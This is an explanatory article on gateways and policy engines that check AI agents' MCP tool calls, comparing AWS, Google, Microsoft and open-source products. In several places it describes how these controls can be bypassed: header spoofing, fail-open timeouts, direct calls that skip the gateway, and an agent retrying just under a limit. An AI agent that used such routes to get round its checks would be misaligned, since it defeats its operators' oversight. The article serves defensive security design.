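# Policy enforcement at the gateway for AI agents' tool calls

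## What a gateway between an agent and its tools does

A gateway for AI agents is a service that sits between agents and the systems they act on, and checks each request against written rules before it runs. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions and software called a harness carries them out. The model itself only produces text. The harness sends it input, reads its output and runs the actions specified there. The model reaches a database, a payment system or a mailbox through a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the amount of a payment.

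Developers used to write separate code to connect each agent to each system. The AI company Anthropic published a common format for these connections, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024, and the Linux Foundation now oversees it. A program that offers tools through MCP is called a tool server, and any agent that follows the standard can list and call its tools. A local tool server runs on the same machine as the agent, while others run elsewhere on a network and answer over HTTP, the protocol of the web. In July 2026, the MCP project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

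The gateway sits between agents and tool servers, where it can read, allow, change or refuse each request. Companies have long used API gateways between ordinary programs in a similar way. Those gateways are designed for callers that follow routes a programmer fixed in advance, but an agent chooses its next call at run time, often based on the result of the last one, so permission to reach an address does little to determine what the agent will do there. Snowflake's *The Enterprise Guide to MCP Gateways* (2026) makes this argument at length, though Snowflake is a vendor and draws the contrast rather sharply.

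Models break rules in their instructions too often for anyone to treat those instructions as a security boundary. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives the clearest argument for putting the checks elsewhere. A model can act on the outside world only through its harness and then a tool, so a check between the two works the same way whatever the model attempts. AWS acknowledges that checks inside the tools' own code are more reliable than instructions, but they are spread across many services and hard to audit. Fixed workflows remove the freedom that makes an agent useful, and a person who has to approve every step soon tires of reading the requests. A gateway can check only the traffic that passes through it.

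### A refund, message by message

*Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, AWS's tutorial for its agent-hosting service, uses the example of a retailer that gives its customer-service agent one tool, for refunds, and sets one rule, which allows refunds under $1,000. Suppose a customer writes that a $500 coffee machine arrived broken and asks for a refund.

The harness first has to find out which tools exist, so it asks for the list:

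```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/list"}
```

The gateway reads this message, can note who sent it, and passes it on. The reply, without a few housekeeping fields, looks like this:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "result": {"tools": [
  {"name": "process_refund",
   "description": "Refund a customer, in whole dollars",
   "inputSchema": {
     "type": "object",
     "properties": {"amount": {"type": "integer"}},
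     "required": ["amount"]}}]}}
```

The `inputSchema` works like a blank form. Here it has a single compulsory field, a whole number. The reply travels back through the gateway, which can alter it, for example by leaving out tools that this agent may never use. It can also rename tools. Two servers may each offer a tool with the name `search`, and the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page advises software that merges several lists to add a prefix. (On AWS's gateway the refund tool's full name is `RefundTarget___process_refund`; the messages here shorten it.)

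The harness then adds the tool's name, description and form to the text it gives the model. The model, which also has the customer's complaint, responds with a request to use the tool, and the harness turns that into a second message:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "process_refund",
            "arguments": {"amount": 500}}}
```

The gateway can then forward the call unchanged or refuse it, in which case the tool server never receives it. In AWS's tutorial, the $500 refund goes through, but a second test call, for $2,000, does not. The gateway can also change the call before forwarding it. A common change, which Snowflake recommends, is to attach a credential that the agent never holds. In every case, the gateway can log the call and the decision. The result of a successful call returns through the gateway, which can inspect it before the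 agent sees it.

How much the model is told about a refusal depends on which of MCP's two types of error the gateway returns. Protocol errors cover unknown tools and malformed requests, and the harness may show them to the model. Tool execution errors cover failed calls, invalid input and breaches of business rules, and the harness should show them to the model so it can correct the call and retry. MCP lists gateway refusals under neither type, so whoever builds the gateway chooses which to use. An agent that receives the message "the limit is $1,000" can explain this to the customer or hand the case to a person, but it might also try again with $999.

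The example also shows how little information a gateway may have. It can compare 500 with 1,000, but it cannot determine from this message whether the customer ever bought a coffee machine, what the machine cost, or whether the agent has confused one customer with another, which AWS lists among the mistakes such an agent could make. A rule about the age of an order requires a date, so the tool's designer has to add a field for one. The model then fills in that field, and the gateway will apply the rule even if the date is wrong.

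### The decision and its enforcement

A policy is one or more rules stating which calls an agent may make and under what conditions. AWS writes the refund policy in Cedar, its own policy language. The policy lets anyone call the refund tool through the gateway when the amount is less than 1,000. The policy engine compares each request with the policies and returns allow or deny.

"Anyone" refers to the principal, which is the person, agent or service whose request the engine evaluates. For simplicity, the tutorial doesn't restrict the principal and turns off the gateway's own identity check, so anyone who knows the gateway's address can submit a $999 refund. An amount limit alone restricts what callers can do but doesn't identify them. AWS tells readers to turn the identity check on in production.

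In most products, a policy engine decides whether to allow a tool call, and a separate gateway enforces that decision. Security engineers call these the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes policies stored in an engine that an administrator attaches to a gateway. Google splits the work further. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, the gateway delegates permission decisions to a service that checks the company's existing access rules. It can also delegate content screening to another service, Model Armor, or send requests to an engine that the customer supplies.

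The separation is attractive mainly because it lets a security team change a limit without touching the agent's code. But it also means the gateway can forward a call after the engine returns "deny," if someone left the engine in log-only mode, which records decisions without enforcing them. Google calls this mode "dry run," and it is useful for testing a new rule on real traffic. When a policy seems to have no effect, AWS advises checking that the engine is in enforcing mode.

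AWS and Google both start from default deny, meaning the gateway refuses anything that no rule expressly permits. An AWS gateway with an engine attached in enforcing mode but no policies in it blocks every tool call. Google's gateway allows traffic only to resources that an administrator has authorized. It also blocks tools and servers missing from the company's register of approved ones, although an administrator can relax this second restriction. Under default deny, a tool newly added to a server is unavailable until somebody writes a rule for it. Legitimate calls that no rule permits also fail until someone notices and writes the missing rule.

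### What MCP provides for authorization

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has its own authorization scheme, which its *Authorization* (2026) page makes optional. For tool servers that use HTTP, the scheme follows OAuth 2.1, a version of the standard that lets a user grant one service limited access to an account on another. An authorization server interacts with the user and issues an access token, a string that the agent's software attaches to every request. The tool server must confirm that the token is valid and was issued for that server. Tokens carry scopes, which are labels such as `files:read` that specify what the holder may do. If a token lacks a scope that a call needs, the server should refuse the call and list the scopes it requires, and the agent's software can then request a broader token. Local tool servers that exchange messages with the agent without HTTP don't use this scheme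 and take their credentials from settings on the machine.

A scope could give the retailer's agent access to the refund tool, but the $1,000 limit is harder to express. The MCP specification lets a server determine the required scopes from a call's arguments, so a server could require one scope for small refunds and another for large ones. The server's programmers would have to build that rule themselves, because MCP includes no language for writing such rules and no component for testing them. MCP also leaves the internal workings of the authorization server to whoever runs it.

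When Microsoft introduced its own toolkit, it described the gap as the lack of a built-in checkpoint to establish, before a call runs, whether this agent may use this tool with these arguments at this moment. That description is accurate for the protocol but slightly understates the role of tool servers, which the specification requires to "implement proper access controls". The specification does not define "proper", so a company that uses servers from thirty suppliers may get thirty interpretations. It also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call.

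### What a gateway can read since July 2026

Until this summer, a gateway had to open the body of a message and parse the JSON to find out which tool a request would call, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) project called "deep packet inspection". Many gateways never did this. Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, gives the example of a security team that wants to allow at most ten database queries per customer per minute, and none in a certain region from test machines. In most cases Körbächer had seen, nobody wrote such rules, and MCP traffic was left ungoverned.

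The revision of 28 July 2026, which WorkOS (2026) described as current in September, moved the essentials to where ordinary network equipment can see them. Every HTTP message begins with headers, short labelled lines ahead of the body, and a refund call must now include these two, alongside a line that gives the protocol version:

```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: process_refund
```

The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) page lists this as a minor change. One of the major changes is the removal of sessions. A client no longer starts with a handshake that later messages rely on. Each request now carries its own protocol version, so a gateway can interpret it without having seen earlier messages.

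Arguments can also go in the headers if the tool's designer marks them. If the amount on the refund form were marked, the call would carry the line `Mcp-Param-Amount: 500`. Only whole numbers, text and true-or-false values can be marked. JSON treats an amount such as 49.99 as a general number, so a designer who wanted the header to include cents would have to express the whole amount in cents. The Model Context Protocol pages also warn designers against marking passwords or personal data, since every machine along the route can read a header.

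The Model Context Protocol proposal behind these header lines forbids treating their values as trusted input for security-sensitive decisions, because they come from a model or a client that may be hostile. The protocol's release post is less guarded and presents them as something gateways can "route and authorize on", so it is unclear how far a gateway may rely on them. A dishonest client could write `get_order` in the header and `process_refund` in the body, and a gateway that checked only the header would pass a refund as a lookup. To prevent this, any server that processes the body must reject a request whose headers don't match it. The gateway's decision therefore depends on a check that the tool server makes afterwards.

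Older clients further weaken policy enforcement based on headers, because earlier versions of the protocol don't require headers and body to agree. The proposal therefore advises a gateway that enforces policy on headers to check the version header and reject anything older, and Körbächer urges platform teams to add this check immediately. The alternative is to send older traffic to a gateway that parses bodies. Companies will need one or the other for a while, because AWS's *MCP went stateless* tells operators to keep their old session infrastructure running until the last 2025-era client has gone. The headers are useful for counting calls and routing them to the right server, but a gateway should still read the body to enforce a limit on refunds.

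### The arrival of the products

The products came before the headers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) announced a preview of Amazon's policy service on 2 December 2025, and AWS made the service generally available in thirteen of its regions on 3 March 2026. In April, Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* announced an open-source package whose policy engine intercepts an agent's actions before they run. Google launched its platform for building and governing agents on 22 April, and Gerstenhaber and Bachman (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, powering the next wave of agents*, compared the platform's gateway to air traffic control. Forrester's *Google Cloud Next 2026* noted that the platform's agent identity component was generally available but that most of the other components were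 still in preview.

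## Where products place the check

A gateway can apply a rule only to the calls that reach it, and products route calls to it in different ways. Amazon gives the agent's developer an address to call. Google redirects the network traffic of agents that it hosts. Microsoft's Foundry platform replaces a tool's address with the gateway's when a developer adds the tool. Open-source gateways leave the routing to whoever installs them. Microsoft also has a toolkit that runs the check inside the agent's own program, so calls don't pass through a separate service.

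### Amazon AgentCore Gateway

To use Amazon's gateway, the developer enters its address in the agent's settings, where a tool server's address would normally go. AWS's *Core concepts for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* calls each system behind the gateway a "target". The gateway merges the tools of all its MCP targets into one virtual server, so the harness gets a single list in reply to `tools/list`. The gateway also translates between formats, so the refund tool could be a function on Lambda, Amazon's service for running small pieces of code, or an ordinary web API instead of an MCP server.

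When the refund call arrives, the gateway checks the caller's token or AWS signature and consults the policy engine, if it has one. If the call is allowed, the gateway forwards it to the target and supplies the credential, which is either the gateway's own AWS role or an API key or OAuth credential that AWS stores for it. These steps happen outside the agent's code, and according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, enforcement stays reliable however developers built the agent.

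That promise covers requests that pass through the gateway, and a line in the agent's settings sends them there. An agent that has the tool server's address and a working credential for it can skip the gateway. A company can mostly prevent this by keeping the credential only in the gateway, because a direct call would then fail at the tool.

The same gateway can also carry calls to other agents and requests for model output. It passes the agent calls through without merging or translating anything, and it can send the model requests to different providers depending on which model is requested. Since June 2026, its policies can also use Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's screening for harmful content. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) lists five regions where this is available.

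### Google Agent Gateway, outbound and inbound

Google's gateway has two modes. The outbound mode, which Google calls Agent-to-Anywhere, covers calls from agents hosted on Google Cloud to tools, models and other agents anywhere. The inbound mode, Client-to-Agent, covers calls from outside programs, such as the coding assistants Cursor and Claude Code, to agents and tools on Google Cloud.

A developer has to turn on routing from Google Cloud's hosted runtimes to the gateway, though Google Cloud describes the routing as automatic. According to *Route Agent Runtime traffic through Agent Gateway*, the developer names a gateway in the agent's deployment settings, and the deployment fails unless the agent also has an identity issued by the platform. The agent's code can then keep calling the refund server at the server's own address, and the runtime diverts the connection to the gateway.

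The connection is encrypted, so the gateway must decrypt it to read the call. It does this with its own certificate, which the agent's program must trust. Google installs the certificate when it builds an agent from source code. A company that supplies a ready-made container image must add the certificate to it.

The gateway then looks up the refund server in the company's register of approved tools. It calls Identity-Aware Proxy (IAP), the Google service that checks whether the agent's identity has permission to use that server. Permissions can also depend on the tool's name and whether it only reads data or changes something. Model Armor, if the company has turned it on, screens both the request and the reply.

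Default deny here blocks even the services an agent needs for its own operation. Google lists nine of its own services, including logging and secret storage, that an administrator has to allow before an agent works normally. The gateway matches service names exactly and accepts no wildcards. One service can have several names depending on the region and the version of the software library, so an administrator has to register every variant the agent uses. A library update could plausibly block an agent that worked the day before.

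The binding between an agent and its gateway can also fail. Google provides a query that shows which gateway an agent uses, and an empty result means it has none. Companies that don't want to leave the choice to each developer can use Google's organization-wide constraints to limit agents to approved gateways.

Fewer checks are available for inbound calls than for outbound ones. Outbound calls can go through IAP, Model Armor, an engine the customer supplies, and a service that interprets rules written in plain English, with at most four custom authorization policies per gateway. Inbound calls can't use IAP or the customer's engine. Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* limits them to one content check, either Model Armor or the plain-English rules, and recommends Model Armor. A retailer that hosts its refund tool on Google Cloud can therefore screen incoming requests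 for malicious text, but it can't apply the per-agent permissions that outbound calls get by default. It would have to rely instead on the gateway's simpler built-in rules or on checks in the tool. Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace assistant, supports only the outbound direction.

Google normally runs the gateway itself. The other option, in Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page for agent gateways, is to attach it to load balancers or web proxies that the customer already has. In November 2026 Google went further and offered a limited preview for agents on other companies' clouds. Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, describes local proxies that run beside the agents, on Amazon's or Microsoft's Kubernetes services for example, and enforce access rules set centrally at Google. (Kubernetes is software for running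 many containers across a group of machines.)

### Microsoft Foundry and Agent 365

Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building agents, uses Azure API Management, Microsoft's general-purpose API gateway. An administrator first connects an API Management instance to Foundry. When a developer then adds the refund server in Foundry's web portal, Foundry saves an API Management address in place of the server's own, and the agent calls that address. The developer can confirm the change in the tool's settings. Microsoft's *Govern MCP tools by using an AI gateway (preview)* states that Foundry substitutes the address only when someone creates a tool. If a tool was created before the connection, agents keep calling its server directly until someone re-creates the tool.

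The rules are stored in API Management, and administrators edit them in the Azure portal because Foundry's portal has no place for them. Microsoft's examples include limiting calls to 60 a minute from one network address, listing trusted networks, and removing cookies from requests. These rules would suit any web service, but none of them checks the arguments of a tool call, so they would treat a $5,000 refund the same as a $500 one.

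Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing a company's agents, places its main check earlier, when a company adds a tool server. To offer its refund server to agents, the retailer has a developer register it with a command-line tool. An administrator then reviews the registration in the Microsoft 365 admin center, approves it and grants permissions. Calls to the server then go through the Agent 365 tooling gateway, which lets administrators control access and gives the security team a record of use.

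The agent needs an approval too. In Microsoft's *Add and manage tools*, the developer adds each server to a manifest, a file that records the server's name and the OAuth scope it requires. A separate command grants those scopes to the agent once a Global Administrator consents. A library function then reads the manifest, connects the tools and sets up the login. The scopes can be broad. In Microsoft's example, `McpServers.Mail.All` gives the agent access to the mail server's operations, and nothing in the manifest limits whom the agent may email.

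Agent 365 also works with Microsoft's security software, Defender, but the check happens in a different place. When Agent 365 became generally available in spring 2026, Microsoft announced that Defender would be able to block coding agents at run time if they behaved maliciously, for instance by trying to send out sensitive data, and planned a preview for June. Microsoft did not say in the announcement that Defender judges calls at the tooling gateway, so customers shouldn't assume that it does. A third control in the same package works on the network and can restrict agents on employees' devices, and those built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, to approved web destinations.

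### Gateways that an organization runs itself

The open-source program agentgateway handles ordinary web traffic, requests to models, MCP calls and messages between agents. Its website lists Microsoft, AWS and Cisco among its contributors. An operator can give agents the gateway's address, as Amazon does, or have the network redirect their traffic to it.

The second option uses Istio, software that manages connections between programs in a cluster. In the agentgateway guide, a program calls an outside service at its normal address, and an Istio component intercepts the connection and forwards it to the gateway, which passes it on. The refund agent's code would need no change, much as on Google's hosted runtime, but here the company runs every part. Istio diverts only traffic that matches its configuration, so someone has to keep the list of outside services complete.

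The decision can also happen outside agentgateway. Cerbos describes a setup in which agentgateway consults Cerbos's policy engine on every route to a model or tool server, through an interface from Envoy, a widely used open-source proxy. Cerbos sells the engine and so has an interest in this design, but the design does let a company keep rules such as a refund limit in the engine and switch to another gateway that supports the interface without rewriting them.

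IBM's ContextForge works more like Amazon's gateway. Agent Security Index's *MCP gateways & scanners*, a directory updated on 9 November 2026, describes it as a registry and proxy that puts tool servers, other agents and web APIs behind one address. It handles authentication and rate limits, and more than 40 plugins can extend it. (The directory also lists a Microsoft MCP Gateway for Kubernetes, separate from the Foundry and Agent 365 gateways, whose current version accepts only clients that use the July 2026 revision of MCP.)

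Docker MCP Gateway usually runs on a developer's machine. It starts each tool server in a container, a package that isolates a program from the rest of the computer, and passes calls between the harness and the containers. By default, the harness communicates with the gateway through the standard input and output of a local process, so the refund call doesn't cross a network until the tool server contacts the payment system. The gateway can also listen on a network address. Unlike the other gateways here, it routinely assembles and runs commands on the user's computer, which gives it considerable power over that computer.

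### A check inside the agent's program

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is a library that runs inside the agent's program, so it has no network address of its own. Developers add it using one of more than 20 adapters for common agent frameworks. When the model requests a refund, for example, the harness passes the request to the toolkit, which checks it against the policies and returns allow, deny or a demand for human approval. If the request is allowed, the harness calls the refund server directly. Microsoft measured less than a millisecond of added delay per call for typical sets of rules.

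From this position, the toolkit can check calls to tools that are functions in the agent's own program, which a gateway can't see because they produce no network traffic. It can also check calls to web APIs and messages to other agents. It can scan a tool's description before the model reads it, and a tool's reply before the agent receives it.

The disadvantage is that the check runs in the same process as the agent it checks. Any other code in that process could contact the refund server without calling the toolkit, or change the toolkit's rules in memory. This risk is serious for coding agents, which write and run their own code, but may not matter for an agent that can only request calls to a fixed list of tools. A developer can also forget to add the adapter, and no network rule will catch the omission.

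Microsoft's introduction to the toolkit does not discuss this boundary. It presents the toolkit as a layer between the agent's client software and the tool servers, and refers readers to a separate document on known limitations. It also compares the toolkit to mature systems that rely on "centralized, deterministic checks". The toolkit's checks are deterministic, and a company can keep its rules in one central file, but each agent's program still enforces them itself.

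Microsoft ran 45 adversarial prompts against an agent protected only by instructions to the model, and 12 of them (26.67%) led to a violation. A library in the same program takes the policy decision away from the model, but the test doesn't show whether the library would withstand hostile code running beside it.

### The arrangements compared

Google made Agent Gateway generally available in June, as Kevin and Alexandra (2026) announced in *Apigee Bytes*, a Google newsletter. The version numbers of the open-source gateways below come from Agent Security Index.

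| Product | Who operates it | What it routes automatically | Where the decision happens | Release status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon AgentCore Gateway | Amazon | Nothing; the developer gives the agent the gateway's address | Policy engine attached to the gateway | Policy service generally available since March 2026 |
| Google Agent Gateway | Google, or the customer's own proxies | Outbound traffic of hosted agents whose settings name a gateway | IAP, Model Armor or another engine that the gateway calls | Generally available since June 2026; versions for Kubernetes in preview |
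| Microsoft Foundry AI gateway | The customer, on Azure API Management | New MCP tools from the Foundry portal, with exceptions | API Management | Preview |
| Agent 365 tooling gateway | Microsoft | Calls to registered servers after an administrator's approval | Admin center, through approvals and permissions; access control at the gateway | Agent 365 generally available since spring 2026 |
| agentgateway | The customer | Nothing by default; matching outbound traffic if the customer sets up Istio | The gateway or an outside engine | Open source, version 1.7.0 |
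| IBM ContextForge | The customer | Nothing; agents call its address | The gateway and its plugins | Open source, version 1.1.0 |
| Docker MCP Gateway | The user, often on one machine | Nothing; the harness connects to it | The gateway | Open source; use version 0.42.2 or later |
| Agent Governance Toolkit | The agent's developer | Calls that pass through the framework adapter | The agent's own program | Public preview as of April 2026 |

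### When the policy engine does not answer

When a separate engine crashes or takes too long, the gateway that calls it can either fail open, letting the call through unchecked, or fail closed, refusing the call. If it fails closed, every agent behind the gateway stops working until the engine recovers.

Google's `failOpen` setting controls what happens when a check fails or exceeds its time limit, which can range from 10 milliseconds to 10 seconds. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page for authorization extensions gives the default as "false", which produces an error. With "true", processing continues, and any further checks on the gateway still run. Customers set this separately for each engine, so a company could fail closed on permissions and open on content screening.

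Google's instructions have changed on whether the gateway should forward a call when the policy engine doesn't answer in time. In July 2026, every sample configuration in Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* set `failOpen` to "true", including the one for IAP, which checks permissions. By September, Google Cloud had changed all the samples to "false". Both versions used a time limit of one second. A customer who copied the July samples and never updated them may have a gateway that refuses unauthorized refunds when IAP responds in time but forwards them when it takes longer than a second. Default deny doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when the engine reaches a decision. An attacker who could slow the engine down could also get unauthorized calls forwarded.

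In its example, Cerbos configures agentgateway to fail closed, which means the gateway blocks a tool call if it gets no policy decision. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains what Amazon's gateway does with a decision, but not what it does if no decision arrives. Customers who need to know can ask AWS or test it.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of these choices at the payment company PayPal. It covers PayPal's gateway for requests to AI models. A companion platform governs tool calls, but the problem is the same. The gateway rejects a request if the service that checks access is down or an access rule produces an error, and it holds back a request if a required check for personal or payment data cannot finish. PayPal's engineers argue that an access rule which silently lapses during an outage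 "is not a rule". Traffic continues if the service that collects metrics fails, and if an update to the rules fails, the last working version stays in force.

Failing closed is much less disruptive when outages are rare. PayPal reports 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year, for a gateway that more than 12,000 developers use. PayPal runs it in several regions with disaster recovery, so a company with one gateway and one engine should expect more interruptions. In a benchmark with a simulated model provider, PayPal's gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds per request, and no more than 11 milliseconds for 99% of requests.

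Agents can make an outage worse by retrying failed calls. When Google's gateway fails closed, it normally returns a generic server error, and a harness may treat that as a temporary fault and retry the call. In its introduction to the toolkit, Microsoft warns that an agent can retry calls to a failing tool server so aggressively that it brings down other services, and that MCP has no mechanism to stop this. Retries against an overloaded policy engine could do the same. Whoever configures the harness should limit retries before choosing to fail closed.

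### Credentials and attacks on the gateway

A manipulated agent can't reveal a credential that only the gateway holds. With PayPal's gateway, callers present an internal credential, and the gateway obtains the model provider's credential without returning it to them. But anyone who takes over the gateway may be able to use all the credentials that a company once spread over dozens of agents.

Zero Day Initiative (2026), a program that buys and discloses software flaws, reported that Docker Desktop's MCP configuration kept sensitive information in plain text, so any program already running on the machine with low privileges could obtain stored credentials. Docker replied that the flaw affected a beta version.

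The link between gateway and policy engine needs protection too. Google's gateway encrypts its connection to a customer-supplied engine but does not verify the engine's certificate. An impostor at the same address could in principle approve every tool call. Google therefore tells customers to keep the engine inside their private network.

Two published vulnerabilities in Docker's gateway show how an attacker might attack the gateway itself. In the first, from December 2025, a malicious website or advertisement could use a visitor's browser to reach a gateway on the visitor's machine and operate the tools behind it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64443* (2025) classifies this as DNS rebinding, a technique that makes a browser treat a local service as part of the attacker's site. The attack worked only when the gateway was listening on a network address, so the default mode was not affected.

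The second, CVE-2026-55887, was more serious. Docker MCP Gateway starts tool servers from container images and uses labels attached to those images to build the command that starts a container. In its official advisory of 16 June, Docker (2026) rated the severity "High" and reported that a malicious label could insert extra instructions into that command. An attacker could then access the host computer's files and run code there with full administrative rights, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-55887* (2026). The attack required the user to refer to an image that the attacker controlled, or to use a catalog that referred to one.

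A policy on tool calls would not have stopped this attack, because the harmful command ran when the gateway started the server, before any agent had called a tool. The container did not protect the host either, because the inserted instructions could give it access to the host's files. Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026) lists 20 May as the date the flaw was reported to Docker, about four weeks before the advisory. The flaw affects version 0.21.0 and later, until the fix in 0.42.2.

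## How the gateway knows who is calling

Suppose the retailer lets store managers refund up to $1,000 and other staff up to $100, and both groups use the same agent. The gateway can read the amount in the tool call, but the right limit depends on who asked. If a clerk can pass for a manager by typing "I'm the manager" into the chat, the clerk can refund up to $1,000.

Evidence about the principal tends to get lost before a request reaches the tool. Suppose an employee logs in to a chat application and asks for a refund. The application calls the agent, the agent calls the gateway, and the gateway calls the refund service. If each program proves its identity only to the next one, the refund service can confirm that the gateway called it, but not which employee asked for the refund.

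The owner of the refund service then has two bad options. The owner can refuse such calls, or can trust the gateway's own account, which needs access to every customer's orders, and rely on the agent's code to filter out whatever this employee may not see. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* calls that filtering a single point of failure. One bug, or one malicious instruction in the text the model reads, could expose the whole dataset.

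### Acting for a person or as itself

A nightly job that checks stock levels runs on a timer and acts for nobody, so it uses its own identity. The refund agent acts for whichever employee is using it, and its permissions should change with the employee. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends a separate identity for the agent in both cases. When the agent acts for someone, a token carries that person's details alongside the agent's, and the agent never takes over the person's login. If it did, nobody could tell from the logs whether the employee or the agent had taken an action.

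An agent on AWS can access an outside service, such as the customer database Salesforce, in three ways. It can use a service account, which belongs to a program and here has broad access. It can send the employee it is working for to a consent page in a browser, which doesn't work when nobody is there to click. Or AWS can exchange the employee's existing login for a new token that Salesforce accepts as that employee's, which is called on-behalf-of token exchange. Salesforce then returns only the records that the employee may see. AWS prefers the exchange for agents that serve employees, but Salesforce needs a custom handler, and an administrator has to add each employee's identifier from the login service to the matching Salesforce account.

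One agent can also act on a user's behalf with some servers and under its own identity with others. In *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, Stevens (2026) makes this choice separately for each server used by a Google-hosted agent. One query runs on the employee's behalf, the agent uses its own identity for the BigQuery database, and a separate backend sends email after approval.

### Signed claims and the model's output

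On AWS, a gateway that uses OAuth gets its information about the caller from a JSON Web Token. The company's login service, or identity provider, writes statements about the user, called claims, in the token and signs them. Changing a claim invalidates the signature. According to AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the gateway checks the signature before the policies are applied, so a request with a forged token never reaches them.

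In the scheme that AWS's *Schema constraints* sets out, the principal then has the type `OAuthUser`. Its id comes from the `sub` claim, short for subject, and the other claims become tags that a rule can test. AWS's *Policy Overview* gives an example in which the gateway combines a token with a refund call to build one request for the policy engine:

| Part of the request | Value in the example | Where it comes from |
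|---|---|---|
| Principal | `user-123` | The signed token |
| Tags | Username, scope, role | The signed token |
| Action | The refund tool | The tool call, as the model wrote it |
| Input | Order 12345, $450 | The tool call, as the model wrote it |
| Resource | The gateway | The gateway's own settings |

The role comes from the identity provider, and the model cannot alter it. The model chose the tool, the order number and the amount, perhaps after reading a message from a dishonest customer.

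Rules can still safely use some of the model's output. The refund service will pay whatever amount the call contains, so a limit on the amount caps the loss even if the model got the figure wrong. A field such as `approved_by_manager` is no safer than an order date that the model fills in, because the model can enter "true" when no manager has approved anything. Rules should therefore take facts about people from the token and use the arguments to limit what the call does. Nothing in the request connects `user-123` with order 12345, so the refund service must also check whether this employee may handle that order.

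Teleport, which sells access-control software, describes a small program at the gateway that copies the username and roles from the checked token into the tool call's arguments. This helps tools that can't read tokens, but it mixes verified facts from the identity provider with text from the model, so rule writers have to remember which fields the gateway filled in. A client that can reach the tool without going through the gateway could put any name in those fields.

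A valid signature also doesn't make a claim true. In an example with Sales and Finance staff, AWS adds a `department` claim at login from the employee's directory entry. If someone moves from Sales to Finance and nobody updates the entry, the token will contain the old department and pass every check.

An `OAuthUser` can be an agent, as in AWS's refund example, where the username is `refund-agent`. Conventions differ on whom `sub` should identify. AWS describes one arrangement in which `sub` identifies the agent and a separate `onBehalfOf` claim identifies the user. DataRobot's *Delegation chains, the confused deputy, and the protocols you actually deploy* recommends keeping the original principal in `sub` and using a separate claim, `act`, to list every agent involved. A rule that tests the principal's id would check the agent under AWS's arrangement and the user under DataRobot's, so whoever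 writes the rule needs to know which convention the token issuer follows.

### Carrying the user's identity to the service

A gateway can't simply pass the employee's token to the tool. *Bind Every MCP Token to One Server*, which martyn (2026) wrote for the gateway vendor Zuplo, explains that the Model Context Protocol forbids tool servers from forwarding tokens they receive. A service that receives a forwarded token might treat the request as the server's own. If servers didn't check that each token was issued for them, a token for a public order-lookup server would also work on an internal billing server that trusts the same login service.

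HKU SPACE's *Implement on-behalf-of token exchange for multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, a copy of an AWS post, describes how AWS's gateway exchanges the employee's token for a new one issued for the service it is about to call. The agent's developer doesn't have to write that step.

The service that holds the data can then enforce the limit itself. In AWS's Sales and Finance example, the agent has no standing access to the table of customer records. It presents the employee's signed token and receives a credential that lasts 15 minutes and covers only records from the employee's department. If someone tricks the agent into requesting Finance records during a Sales employee's session, AWS refuses the request. Access rules can't check the department for documents in Bedrock Knowledge Bases, AWS's document-search service, so the agent's own code has to filter by department.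 AWS suggests a separate document store for each department where stricter isolation matters.

### AWS account identities

A gateway on AWS can instead authenticate callers through IAM, Amazon's system of accounts and roles. The principal then has the type `IamEntity`. Its id is the caller's full AWS name, but it has no tags, so a rule can't check the caller's department or job title, only whether the name matches an exact value or a pattern.

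A pattern that identifies callers by role name can match more callers than intended. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes one that matches a role called `AdminRole` in any AWS account. Whoever runs an account chooses its role names, so a stranger's account could also contain an `AdminRole`. The pattern would match that role too, although the gateway's other access controls would still have to admit the caller. For a rule about a single role, AWS recommends the exact name.

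The larger limitation is that a role usually identifies a program, not the person using it. If clerks and managers use an agent that calls the gateway under one role, the policy engine cannot distinguish their requests. *Security and access controls* confirms that when callers authenticate through IAM, AWS's ready-made harness does not pass individual users' identities to tools, and on-behalf-of exchange is unavailable. IAM is adequate for the stock-checking job, but the refund agent needs OAuth tokens. Each gateway accepts only one of the two methods, which the company chooses when it creates the gateway. A company with both kinds of agent therefore needs either to run two gateways or to use OAuth tokens for its scheduled jobs as well.

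### A cryptographic identity for each agent

According to Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview*, every agent deployed on Google's hosted runtime gets a unique name in the format of SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, and a certificate valid for 24 hours. By default, Google ties the agent's access tokens to that certificate, so a stolen token won't work outside the agent's runtime. Calls through Agent Gateway carry further proof that the caller holds the right key.

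Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* argues that an agent identity is more secure than a service account because it belongs to one agent and lasts only as long as that agent does. But if a developer deletes an agent and deploys an identical replacement under the same name, the replacement gets a new identity, and an administrator has to grant its permissions again.

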